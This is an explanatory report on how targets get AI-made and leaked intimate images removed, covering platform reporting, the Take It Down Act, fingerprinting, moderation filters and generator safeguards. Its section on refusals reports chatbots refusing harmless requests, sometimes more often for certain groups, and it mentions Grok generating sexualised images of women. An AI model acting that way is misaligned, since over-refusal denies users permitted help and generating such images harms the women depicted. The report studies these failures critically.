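A platform has to locate an image before it can remove it, so the target has to find each copy. Harlan and colleagues warn that her searches and clicks may push the image higher in search results and recommendations. If an abusive partner has put spyware on her phone, he may also see what she is looking for. Harlan and colleagues don't estimate how often either happens.

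One interview participant no longer had copies of the photos that thieves had stolen from them in a Snapchat breach. To report the photos to Google, they had to find them on sites that publish such images, take screenshots and send those in. They deleted the screenshots after each report, but had to repeat the process five more times when reports failed or the photos reappeared. They also worried that someone might hack Google and steal the images again.

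Targets may need to keep evidence that they find distressing. Another participant deleted abusive messages on Discord because she found them hard to look at, which left her without the evidence to report them. A target who wants to involve the police or a court needs to save the page before she reports it, since a successful report removes it. Even then she may not know who posted the image. One woman's lawyer needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to get Instagram to reveal who had been sending messages about her.

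### Choosing a category and proving identity

The seven platforms put intimate images under very different headings.

| Platform | Where the in-app or in-browser report starts | Reporting without an account |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content" | Separate form |
| TikTok | "Violence or abuse" or "Sexual content" | Separate form |
| X | "Private or Non-Consensual Content" | Possible |
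| Reddit | "Non-consensual intimate media" or "US Take It Down Act" | Possible, but Reddit prefers reports from logged-in users |
| Snapchat | "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes" | Possible, but Snapchat warns that it may limit the investigation |
| Google Search | "It shows a sexual image of me" | Possible, but Google promises faster help to people who sign in |

Some of the platforms' wording doesn't fit fake images well. Snapchat's reporting category is worded as if a real nude exists, so a woman whose classmate has put her face on another body may not realise that it covers her. X's policy describes images that were, or appear to be, "taken" without consent. Google's written policy, from 2023, doesn't directly mention AI.

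Most in-app forms also allow only one category per report, though abuse often breaks several rules at once. One participant found an Instagram account that impersonated them using their stolen erotic photos. They could report it as impersonation, harassment or sexual content, so they searched the internet to find out which worked best. They also feared that using different labels in different reports would count against them.

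A target may not know which form to use, either. Facebook and Instagram offer more than one route without explaining whether one is faster. Snapchat asks people to report both in the app and on its website, which doubles the work.

She then has to show that the image is of her and that she didn't agree to it. Meta accepts any one of three signs that an image is non-consensual: a vengeful context, such as a caption; confirmation from an independent source, such as the police or the press; or a report from the person shown or someone with the same name. If a fake has a neutral caption and no journalist has written about it, only the third sign is available, as in the Instagram case before the Oversight Board.

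Some check is reasonable, because otherwise anyone could have anyone else's pictures removed. Harlan and colleagues suggest checking after removal instead of before. The platform would remove the image as soon as someone states that it shows them without their consent, and restore it if the claim is found to be false. A participant who had used copyright law to get her images removed proposed something similar, with a signed statement in place of proof of ownership.

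Reporting can also get the target into trouble. As a teenager, one participant reported someone on Discord who had offered her money for sexual images. Moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment", and she couldn't use the platform for several days. When she later reported abuse to Reddit, she described only part of what had happened because she feared another ban.

### Waiting, appealing and repeating

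None of the seven platforms gave a clear timetable or a way to ask follow-up questions. X came closest by promising a notification after "a few days". The image often stays visible to others in the meantime, and a few days is long enough for people to copy it. One woman's photo stayed on Tumblr for two weeks after it was posted and had spread to other sites by the time Tumblr acted.

Many reports get no answer. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the British charity Refuge, in which more than half of the people who had reported intimate image abuse heard nothing from the platform. In the same study, 41% had reported content more than three times to try to get a reply.

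A refusal can be as hard to deal with as no reply. One woman reported accounts that used her nude photo as a profile picture and sent her insults, and Instagram told her they didn't break its rules. Participants generally received automated messages that offered no way to appeal. Several said they would rather have a clear refusal with reasons than silence, because they could then correct the report or try another site.

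Few platforms publish figures that would show how common refusals are. Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. The rest could include duplicates and mistaken reports as well as real abuse that Reddit left up. X disclosed 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. Meta, TikTok and Snapchat don't count such images separately from other sexual content.

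Removal may not last. The participant whose photos came from the Snapchat breach got Google to drop links to them, but the sites then uploaded the photos again. The participant filled in Google's form every two or three days, four to six times in all. Another participant, who was impersonated on Instagram, reported the account every day and asked 10 to 15 friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled it for three days. Friends can help only if the target is willing to tell them about the account, which is harder when it shows her naked.

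Ten participants could say how long they had to keep reporting. Three needed less than a day, and the other seven needed from several months to two or three years. Two more were still reporting when they were interviewed. Some people had deliberately given up looking for new copies, so the end of reporting doesn't mean that every copy was gone.

### Institutional betrayal

Qiwei and colleagues interpret these experiences as "institutional betrayal", a term from psychology for when an institution that people trust or depend on, such as a university or an army, makes a trauma worse by how it responds or fails to respond. For example, a university that disbelieves a student who reports a rape causes her a second harm. The researchers argue that platforms can do the same, because often only the platform can remove the image, discipline the person who posted it and hand over the evidence.

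The researchers searched the interviews for examples of the 12 items in an existing questionnaire on institutional betrayal, such as making reporting difficult or punishing people who report, and found examples of nearly all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the participants never filled in the questionnaire, and anyone who looks for 12 kinds of failure in long interviews with people who struggled to get help will probably find most of them. The theory also assumes that people start with some trust in the institution or dependence on it, but a few participants had expected little from platforms.

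The idea is still useful because it separates the harm the harasser causes from the harm the platform causes. The platform can't undo the harasser's decision to post a fake, but it controls how many times the target has to report it.

Poor handling of reports also helps to explain why some people withdraw from public life. One participant used to post almost every thought on social media and now rarely posts, out of what they called paranoia. Another stopped using Instagram and Facebook after Meta repeatedly failed to deal with her reports, and lost accounts she had spent years building. The abuse came first in both cases, but the second participant blamed Meta for her decision to leave.

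### The 2024 audit of X

One experiment suggests that platforms can remove images quickly when the law gives them a reason to. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues generated nude images of five women who don't exist, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that they didn't resemble anyone real. They posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. They then reported the posts from five accounts as copyright violations and the rest as non-consensual nudity.

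X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 images in the nudity group within three weeks. It didn't reply to those reports or take any action against the accounts.

The likely reason is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to act promptly on valid copyright notices. In 2024 no federal law required platforms to remove intimate images of adults, so X had only its own policy to follow.

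X may have made far fewer than 50 separate decisions about the 50 reports. It removed all the copyright-group images of the same woman within minutes of each other, so it may have made only five decisions in that group. Even counting five decisions per group, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the type of report made no difference, the probability that all five removals would be in the copyright group is 1 in 252. But X might have neglected its queue of nudity reports during those weeks, and the experiment can't show how X behaved at other times or how other platforms behave.

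The posts were also unusual in that they came from new accounts and averaged eight views. X might have reacted faster to a fake of a well-known woman. The nudity form required an official identity document, which an invented woman doesn't have. The missing document could have led X to reject the reports, but X never asked for more information, although it had done so when the researchers tested a copyright report that was too short.

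Most people with a fake of themselves can't use the faster route, a copyright complaint, because copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photo. The researchers could use it only because their invented women claimed to own the images. A real target might own the selfie behind a fake, but usually not an official portrait or a school photo. The form also asked for a street address, and X passed the complainant's name and address on to the person who had posted the image, which could be more dangerous for someone with a stalker than leaving the image up.

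Since the audit, federal law has begun requiring platforms to remove intimate images after a valid request, and X has added an option for these requests to its reporting form. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. A new version could add a third group of reports using this option, which would show whether the law has closed the gap.

### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable adult, whether real or AI-made, without consent if doing so causes harm or is meant to. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. That duty applies to public sites and apps that mainly host material from users or regularly publish non-consensual intimate images.

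The law firm Latham & Watkins lists what a valid request must contain:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual
- contact details

The request doesn't have to include an identity document, and a representative can sign it, so a target can leave some of the work to a friend or lawyer. Once the platform receives the request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

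The deadline should mainly shorten the wait for removal. If the woman on Tumblr had sent a valid request on the day her photo appeared, the site would have had to remove it within 48 hours instead of leaving it up for two weeks. But she still has to find the image, and the 48 hours begin only when the platform receives her request, so a fake she discovers after a month can stay up for a month and two days. If the platform refuses to remove it, the Act gives her no standard way to appeal. The Act also has no safeguard against false complaints, so platforms may remove lawful images.

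#### How much time the Act could save

The duty to remove copies could save a target more work than the deadline does. Suppose someone has posted the same fake 40 times across five sites, and each report takes 20 minutes. Reporting every copy would take the target about 13.3 hours. If each site finds the other copies it hosts after one report, she needs only five reports, which take about 1.7 hours.

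| Situation | Reports | Time |
|---|---|---|
| She reports every copy | 40 | 13.3 hours |
| Each site finds its own copies after one report | 5 | 1.7 hours |
| The same, but 10 of the 40 copies are altered and need their own reports | 15 | 5 hours |
| She reports every copy, and has to send each report four times | 160 | 53.3 hours |

These figures leave out the time she spends searching for the image, saving evidence and checking whether it has come back.

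The first row is close to how X worked in 2024. Before their main experiment, Qiwei and colleagues reported one of two identical images for copyright infringement and found that X left the other up, even when the same account had posted both.

How close the Act brings targets to the second row depends on the words "identical" and "known". "Identical" may not include a copy that someone has cropped, mirrored or captioned. "Known" could mean only the copies that a platform has already noticed, although the duty to make reasonable efforts to identify copies suggests that the platform has to do some searching. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reminded large platforms of their duties in May 2026, it described the requirement as removing "all identical copies". The Act also doesn't require one site to search another, so the target in this example still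 has to make at least five reports.

#### Enforcement up to December 2026

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them. The week before, it had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X.

On 20 May, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In its template for the letters, the FTC alleges that the companies have failed to give people a way to request removal, and tells the companies to contact it within 48 hours to discuss how they will comply. It mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but adds that the letter is not a formal finding that the company broke the law.

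The letters apply the Act broadly. Harlan and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act covers AI tools that don't host material from users, while the FTC said it had reason to believe that it covered these sites. But a removal form on a nudify site would do little for most targets, because a user can download the fake in seconds and post it elsewhere, and the woman in the photo will rarely know which tool made it.

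If the FTC treated each ignored request as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 would face a fine of up to about $5.3 million, which looks large for a small site but modest for a large one. As of early December, the agency doesn't appear to have sued or fined any platform under the Act. Platforms may be complying, or investigations may take longer than six months. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond.

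A target whose removal request goes unanswered has to file another form to start enforcement. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises people to report the platform to the agency if the image is still up after 48 hours. In the example with five sites, if two miss the deadline, she has two more reports to file. These reports may help the FTC build a case that protects other people, but in this advice the FTC presents them as a way to hold platforms accountable and doesn't promise to get the image removed.

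People also need to know that the process exists. The FTC scheduled a December information event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), which may reach people who wouldn't visit the agency's website.

Prosecutors have achieved more so far. James Strahler received 15 years in prison (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). His crimes involved numerous victims, threats of violence, and both real and AI-made sexual images, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for posting a single fake. The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Seizing a site can remove many women's images at once, without a separate request from each of them.

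Slow or confusing removal also creates a market for people who promise to fix the problem. In October 2026 the FTC sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" service for people being blackmailed with sexual images. The FTC accused the operator of misleading customers into believing the service would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the business but has not yet ruled on the accusations.

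### Submitting fingerprints to StopNCII

The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, a service that lets a target act on several platforms at once. She selects an image on her own phone or computer, and the software calculates the image's digital fingerprint there. Only the fingerprint leaves her device, and participating platforms can use it to remove or block copies.

This has clear advantages over separate reports, because she submits the image's fingerprint only once, without a stranger having to look at the image, and can do so before anyone has posted it. If someone threatens to publish a fake and sends her a copy as proof, she can fingerprint that copy the same day. Most of the seven platforms in the walkthrough take part, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X.

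But participation is voluntary, and a site that exists to publish such images has no reason to join. The service can't check private or encrypted messages, and it doesn't replace reports about images that are already online. It's unclear how many uploads it stops, because Harlan and colleagues describe how it works but don't measure its results. One of them, Cailin Crockett, is also a consultant to StopNCII, and the service's staff checked the paper's description of it. That makes the description more likely to be accurate, but it isn't an independent evaluation.

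The main difficulty with fakes is that a target can fingerprint only an image she has. She may still have the original of a leaked photo on her phone, but she has to find a fake and save a copy before she can fingerprint it. Fingerprinting the ordinary portrait used to make the fake wouldn't help, because the two images are different.

Others can sometimes submit the fingerprint for her. StopNCII accepts fingerprints from partner platforms and from organisations that support victims, and Meta has announced that it will share fingerprints of non-consensual images it has confirmed and removed. If a friend reports a fake on Instagram and Meta removes it, Snapchat could then block the same file, even if the woman in it has never heard of StopNCII. The FTC has encouraged platforms to consider sharing fingerprints, but they don't have to.

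Small changes to a file can also prevent a match. The target may need to submit separate fingerprints for screenshots and AI-altered versions, and a video's fingerprint won't match an edited copy. StopNCII therefore works much better against someone who posts one fake 50 times than against someone who makes 50 different fakes. The target would have to find and fingerprint each different fake, and a nudify tool can produce new images faster than she can find them.

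To find a fake that nobody has fingerprinted, a platform would have to search for the victim's face rather than a known file. YouTube does this for videos, but only for people who have enrolled in its registry.

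## Filters that silence the people they are meant to protect

People can report abuse only after someone has noticed it. A platform can avoid that delay by using software to filter everything people post, and the target doesn't have to do anything. But the filter often wrongly flags posts by the people it should protect, because those who face a lot of abuse also have the most reason to write about it.

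A filter that looks for threatening words may remove a post in which a woman quotes a threat so that others can recognise the sender. Filters can also remove posts in which a survivor describes an assault, a teacher explains consent to teenagers, or a gay man greets a friend with an old slur.

Many moderation filters are classifiers, programs that learn to score posts from examples people have labelled as abusive or harmless. If a word appears mostly in the abusive examples, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a warning sign. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, quote two sentences from a public test set, "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." Only the second is an attack, but both contain "queer", which a classifier may have learned to treat as a warning sign.

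Some newer filters are language models that apply a written policy to each post. They are better at using the rest of the sentence, but still make many of the same mistakes.

### Why most removals can be mistakes

Harmless posts greatly outnumber abusive ones, so even a low error rate can produce many wrongful removals. Suppose an online community writes 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are abusive. A filter catches 90% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. A second community of the same size writes in a dialect the filter handles badly, and there it wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts.

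| | First community (2% error rate) | Second community (4% error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts removed | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,980 | 3,960 |
| All removals | 2,880 | 4,860 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 69% | 81% |

The platform could truthfully say that its filter leaves up 98% of harmless posts in the first community, even though more than two thirds of the posts it removes there are harmless. Someone who writes 500 harmless posts a year would lose about 10 of them in the first community and 20 in the second.

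The share of mistakes also depends on how common abuse is. If 10,000 of the first community's posts were abusive, the same filter would remove 9,000 abusive posts and 1,800 harmless ones, and only 17% of its removals would be mistakes. Such a filter is therefore much easier to justify for replies to someone under attack than for everything on a platform.

### Error rates by group

Researchers have known for years that error rates differ between groups, and Sabadin and colleagues summarise the older work. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The training labels were part of the problem, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues tested a widely used toxicity scorer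 on the tweets of prominent American drag queens, and it rated many of their accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults partly to cope with hostility, and the scorer treated the insults as real. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) also cites an earlier study of disproportionate removals among conservative, transgender and Black social media users.

Those studies tested systems that are now old, but more recent tests find similar problems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that toxic-bert, another widely used model, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Platforms act only on scores above a threshold, so this average doesn't show how often harmless posts are flagged. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports error rates for a collection of harmless queer slang, of which one classifier flagged 7.81% as toxic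 and another 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, along with some other slang.

Commercial services make such errors too. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that they relied too much on words that name a group, such as "Muslim" or "Jewish", to detect hate speech.

#### Quoting hate in order to object to it

Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems in 11 languages. The harmless sentences in the test closely resembled hate and included counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hateful words to object to them. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to showing what happens when someone quotes abuse she has received.

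In English, the five systems wrongly flagged between 26% and 61% of the harmless sentences. The smallest of the three language models, released in 2025, flagged about 65% of the counter-speech and 52% of the reclaimed slurs. In 2021, four older systems flagged roughly 60 to 82% of the reclaimed slurs in the same English test set, so the 2025 model did only somewhat better.

These rates are much higher than the 2% and 4% in the example because the test uses deliberately difficult sentences, whereas most posts look nothing like hate speech. The three language models were also designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them an interest in showing that filters based on wording fail.

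#### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and one older scorer on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, and about 59% were reclaimed. WildGuard, a filter from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one as harmful, so it barely distinguished between them.

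The other systems did slightly better. Their overall agreement with the community's majority view never exceeded 0.30, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every system scored below zero. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems, both from OpenAI, beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the systems' instructions.

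The comparison is a little unfair to the systems because the annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. Members of a community also disagree about reclaimed language, so no filter could satisfy all of them. The test used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were already old by November 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### AI models that refuse to help

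A chatbot can also fail a target of abuse by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal). For example, a woman might paste 40 abusive messages into a chatbot and ask for a dated list to take to the police. If the chatbot refuses because the messages contain threats and slurs, she has to reread them all and write the list herself.

Nobody appears to have measured how often models refuse to document abuse. Researchers could easily test this by asking a model to compile the same kind of list from 40 abusive messages and from 40 polite ones, then comparing the refusals. Related tests already measure how often models refuse harmless prompts about particular groups and whether refusals depend on who is asking.

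*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models on harmless and harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.61% of all harmless prompts. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, a related model, Llama-3-8B, declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

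This caution is probably useful in some ways. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests about transgender people more often than harmful requests about men. If a model learns to be careful whenever certain groups come up, it may refuse both attacks on a group and harmless questions from its members.

#### Who is asking

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to respond to about 2,200 text fragments from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user introduced himself as a Black man, and in others as a White man. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to do the task for the Black user. The other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

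The Black user had to ask again more often, but it's less clear that a safety rule caused the gap. Of 1,743 failures across all versions, only 38 were outright refusals, and the White user received 15 of those, more than any other user. The rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías attribute these to the model's safety training, but unfinished sentences in the prompts could also have caused them.

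The gap almost disappeared when the user wrote the instruction in African American English instead of stating his race. He got more help, but with less of the usual caution and in a slightly more negative tone.

Both studies tested models that are much weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026, which may refuse less often or in different situations.

### Sexual images and lawful adult work

Filters for sexual images have another problem, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication. An adult performer's own photo and a stolen copy of it can be identical. A platform that bans all nudity doesn't have to determine consent, but it also removes lawful adult work and may remove sex education.

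Sex workers need protection from both image abuse and wrongful removal. ESWA's *Toward Safer Intimate Futures* reports interviews with 52 European adults who share intimate images, 23 of them sex workers, about the threats they face and how they try to prevent their images from spreading without consent. A rule that removes sexual images from a platform may protect some of these people and deprive others of their income, and for some it may do both.

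Wording in the US Take It Down Act could also leave sex workers with less protection than other people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), publishing an adult's intimate image is a crime under the Act only if "what is depicted" is not something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. If "what is depicted" means the particular image, the Act excludes only pictures that the person made public. But Techdirt's *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act* points out that the phrase could also mean the body parts or sexual activity shown. On that reading, a woman who had ever sold intimate images might have no protection under the Act's criminal rules, even if someone stole and published a private one.

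### False complaints under the Take It Down Act

The Act's removal process starts with a report rather than a filter, but it can also lead platforms to remove lawful images. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that platforms don't have to check whether a report is true or who made it. The Act has no penalty for knowingly false reports and no procedure for contesting a removal or restoring a lawful image.

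It also gives platforms a reason to remove images they have doubts about. A platform that removes an image in good faith isn't liable, even if the image turns out to be lawful. National Law Review points out that a platform has no such protection if it refuses a removal request because it thinks the image may be lawful.

Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a request to remove an image is valid. If the FTC would fine it the maximum of $53,088 for refusing a valid request, the expected cost of refusing is about $530. Removing the image carries no fine, so a platform that considered only its legal risk would remove it.

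A harasser could exploit this, for example by posing as a transgender woman's representative and reporting the photos she has posted of herself. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* says queer and trans people and sex workers are at particular risk, partly because it considers the FTC's leadership hostile to them. EFF, a US digital rights group, expects services to rely on automated filters to meet the 48-hour deadline, and these filters would make mistakes of their own in addition to those caused by false complaints.

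Some of the critics work with victims. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for image abuse, called the removal provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and probably counter-productive for victims, according to Gizmodo. The National Network to End Domestic Violence strongly supports the law's aim, but warns in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* that a flood of vague or malicious complaints could strain moderation systems. Real targets might then have to wait longer.

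To show how common false requests are, Techdirt has asked platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many removals they later reverse.

Experience with copyright notices suggests the concern is realistic. In *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, Van der Sar reports on a Florida lawsuit in which a publisher of dog photo books accuses a rival of hiring a man to send Meta false copyright notices about the publisher's accounts. According to the lawsuit, the hired man later offered to withdraw the notices if the publisher took its pages down for 30 hours, so that he could get paid. No court has tested these claims yet, but they show how someone could sell false complaints as a service.

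Davis Wright Tremaine notes that copyright law, unlike the Take It Down Act, lets people contest a removal. But copyright law's checks on false notices may be weak. Gedlu (2026), in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, reports that a federal court in Massachusetts allowed copyright holders to send notices based on a subjective belief, even an unreasonable one. EFF, which represents the news outlet that brought the case, plans to appeal. If Congress copied the copyright rules into the Act, a harasser who claimed to believe his own complaint might still escape a penalty.

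Stronger checks could also burden real targets. Requiring an identity document, as X's nudity form did in 2024, would make it harder to pose as someone else, but every target would have to hand one over. A penalty for knowingly false requests would burden honest people much less. A right to appeal would help people whose lawful images are taken down, but a perpetrator could use it too, and the target might then have to respond.

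### What a looser filter would cost

Platforms could reduce wrongful removals by making their filters less strict, but the people whose harmless posts are removed are often also the targets of the abuse that a looser filter would miss.

Suppose the platform cuts the error rate in the second community from the example from 4% to 2%, but the filter then catches only 70% of the abuse instead of 90%. It would remove 1,980 fewer harmless posts and leave up 200 more abusive ones. That may be a good trade if the 200 are mostly crude jokes, and a bad one if they include death threats or fake nudes. Two hundred insults also do less damage when spread over 200 people than when aimed at one woman, who would have to report each of them herself.

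Sabadin and colleagues measured both wrongful flags and missed hate speech. Besides the harmless sentences, they used hateful ones with no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The results for their two larger language models show why a low rate of wrongful flags can be misleading.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
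|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi but also missed the most hate in Hindi, so counting only wrongful flags would make it seem that they treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

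Trying to stop a filter from flagging harmless speech can easily make it miss more abuse. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma filter saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The filter's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, as intended, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change made the filter more lenient without making it better at distinguishing the two.

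A platform doesn't always have to choose between the two errors, because some systems make fewer of both. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, there was almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% and complied with 11.7%. These models are chatbots, but the same should be true of filters. Changing a filter's threshold reduces one error and increases the other, but switching to a better filter can reduce both.

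Human reviewers can catch some of the remaining mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that platforms send uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them. At 30 seconds a post, checking all 4,860 flagged posts in the second community would take about 40 hours, and the reviewers would have to read 900 abusive posts. The platform would also have to decide whether to hide flagged posts until they are reviewed. Leaving them up keeps the abuse visible for longer, but if they are hidden and a woman has quoted a threat to warn others, nobody can see her warning until a reviewer gets to it.

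## Moving the burden to toolmakers and platforms

A filter on a social network acts after someone has made a fake and tried to post it. Companies can also act earlier, when they train an image generator, list an app or process a payment. The woman in the photo then doesn't have to do anything, and may never learn that anyone wanted a fake of her.

Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind these images into 11 categories, from training datasets and AI models to search engines, web hosts and payment processors. Their list shows how many companies could act, but not which could prevent the most abuse. That is hard to judge, partly because the makers of nudify apps don't disclose which AI model they use, so nobody can tell which developers' safeguards would affect those apps.

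### Safeguards inside image generators

An image generator's abilities depend heavily on its training pictures. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, couldn't make fakes of men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. A developer could therefore limit sexual fakes by leaving all sexual images out of the training data. This would require sorting through billions of pictures and would probably make the model worse at medical illustration and life drawing.

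Filtering training data also works imperfectly. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce child sexual abuse material after such filtering. One likely reason is that a model can combine things it learned separately. Other people can also take an open model, which anyone can download, and train it further on the kind of picture its developer left out.

Leaving pictures of identifiable people out of training data mainly protects celebrities. A model trained without pictures of a particular singer can't draw her when a user types her name. But a nudify tool takes the face from the photo the user uploads, so most women are no safer if their own pictures are left out.

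#### Refusing requests and checking results

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests to undress someone. It can also have a second program check each picture before the user sees it, because an innocently worded request can still produce a nude. Neither step shows whether the person in the photo consented, so the safest rule is to refuse every sexual edit of a photo that seems to show a real person. That rule would also block an adult who wanted such a picture of herself, and it might block legitimate edits by a shop that sells swimwear.

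On the biggest services, even good checks let many harmful images through. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. A check that stopped 99% of them would have missed at least 18,000, or 2,000 a day. People have also used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis, according to a WIRED report cited by Ding and colleagues.

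Fewer people seem to request an edit once a tool blocks it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 that asked for changes to a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from around the turn of the year. After X blocked such edits, the institute still found about 33,000 posts in February, then 15,000 in March. The block may not explain the whole fall, because media attention also faded in those months and some people may have switched to another tool. Users typically post these requests as replies to a woman's own picture, so she can still read them even if Grok doesn't make the edit.

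#### Open models and models of one person

A company can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it, and anyone who runs it at home can remove its safeguards. ISD found that 4chan and Telegram users mostly pointed each other to free tools of this kind, while links on X led to commercial nudify sites.

This is a serious limit, but it doesn't make the other safeguards pointless. A teenager who would use a nudify app on impulse may not bother to install and configure software. Nobody seems to have measured what share of users would go to the extra trouble.

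Sites that host models can also refuse models made to imitate one person, though they then have to find out whom each model depicts. After Civitai banned such models, users moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, roughly one in seven of the nearly 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The rest may survive on other sites or private computers, but a model of a particular woman is probably harder to find than it was before the ban.

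### App stores, search engines and adverts

App stores can remove a nudify app for all their users at once. The apps that the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, found in Google's and Apple's stores in January 2026 had earned $117 million. At a commission of 30%, the stores' share would be about $35 million, a small sum for either company. Both companies removed most of the apps after the report.

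In March, ISD searched both stores for terms commonly used to promote nudify apps and still found many of these apps. When it repeated the searches in June, it found none. This suggests that stores can act within months when they want to. But an app that had changed only its description would also have dropped out of the results, and ordinary face-swap and clothes-changing apps can produce the same fakes. The searches also don't measure whether people made fewer fakes.

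App stores also have some power over general-purpose tools. Ding and colleagues say NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes.

App stores have no control over websites. ISD found 181 sites that could turn photos of real people into sexual images, with a combined total of more than 40 million visitors a month. The ten busiest had an estimated 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. Search engines supplied 25% of these visits, links on other websites 16%, social networks 3.6% and display adverts 2.7%. Just over half were direct, such as visits from people who typed the address or had saved it.

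If search engines stopped listing these ten sites, and everyone who now reaches them through search gave up, visits would fall by a quarter. The effect on new users could be larger, because people who now go straight to a site must have heard of it somewhere first.

Removing only the nudify sites from search results wouldn't be enough. ISD found first-page links to nudify tools on Google, Bing and Yahoo, often in articles that recommended particular ones. One such article was on a website about crochet. Hiding all such pages might also hide some journalism and research about the problem. By contrast, all six chatbots that ISD asked for a list of nudify apps refused.

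Advertising companies already ban adverts for nudify tools but don't always enforce the ban. Between April and July 2025, advertisers placed more than 600 identical adverts for one of these tools on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed some, but others appear to have run for months. Better checks would take staff time and lose Meta some advertising revenue.

### Payment and hosting

Payment companies can make selling nudify tools less profitable without having to find any of the images the tools produce. In 2025, 47 US attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop serving sellers of these tools.

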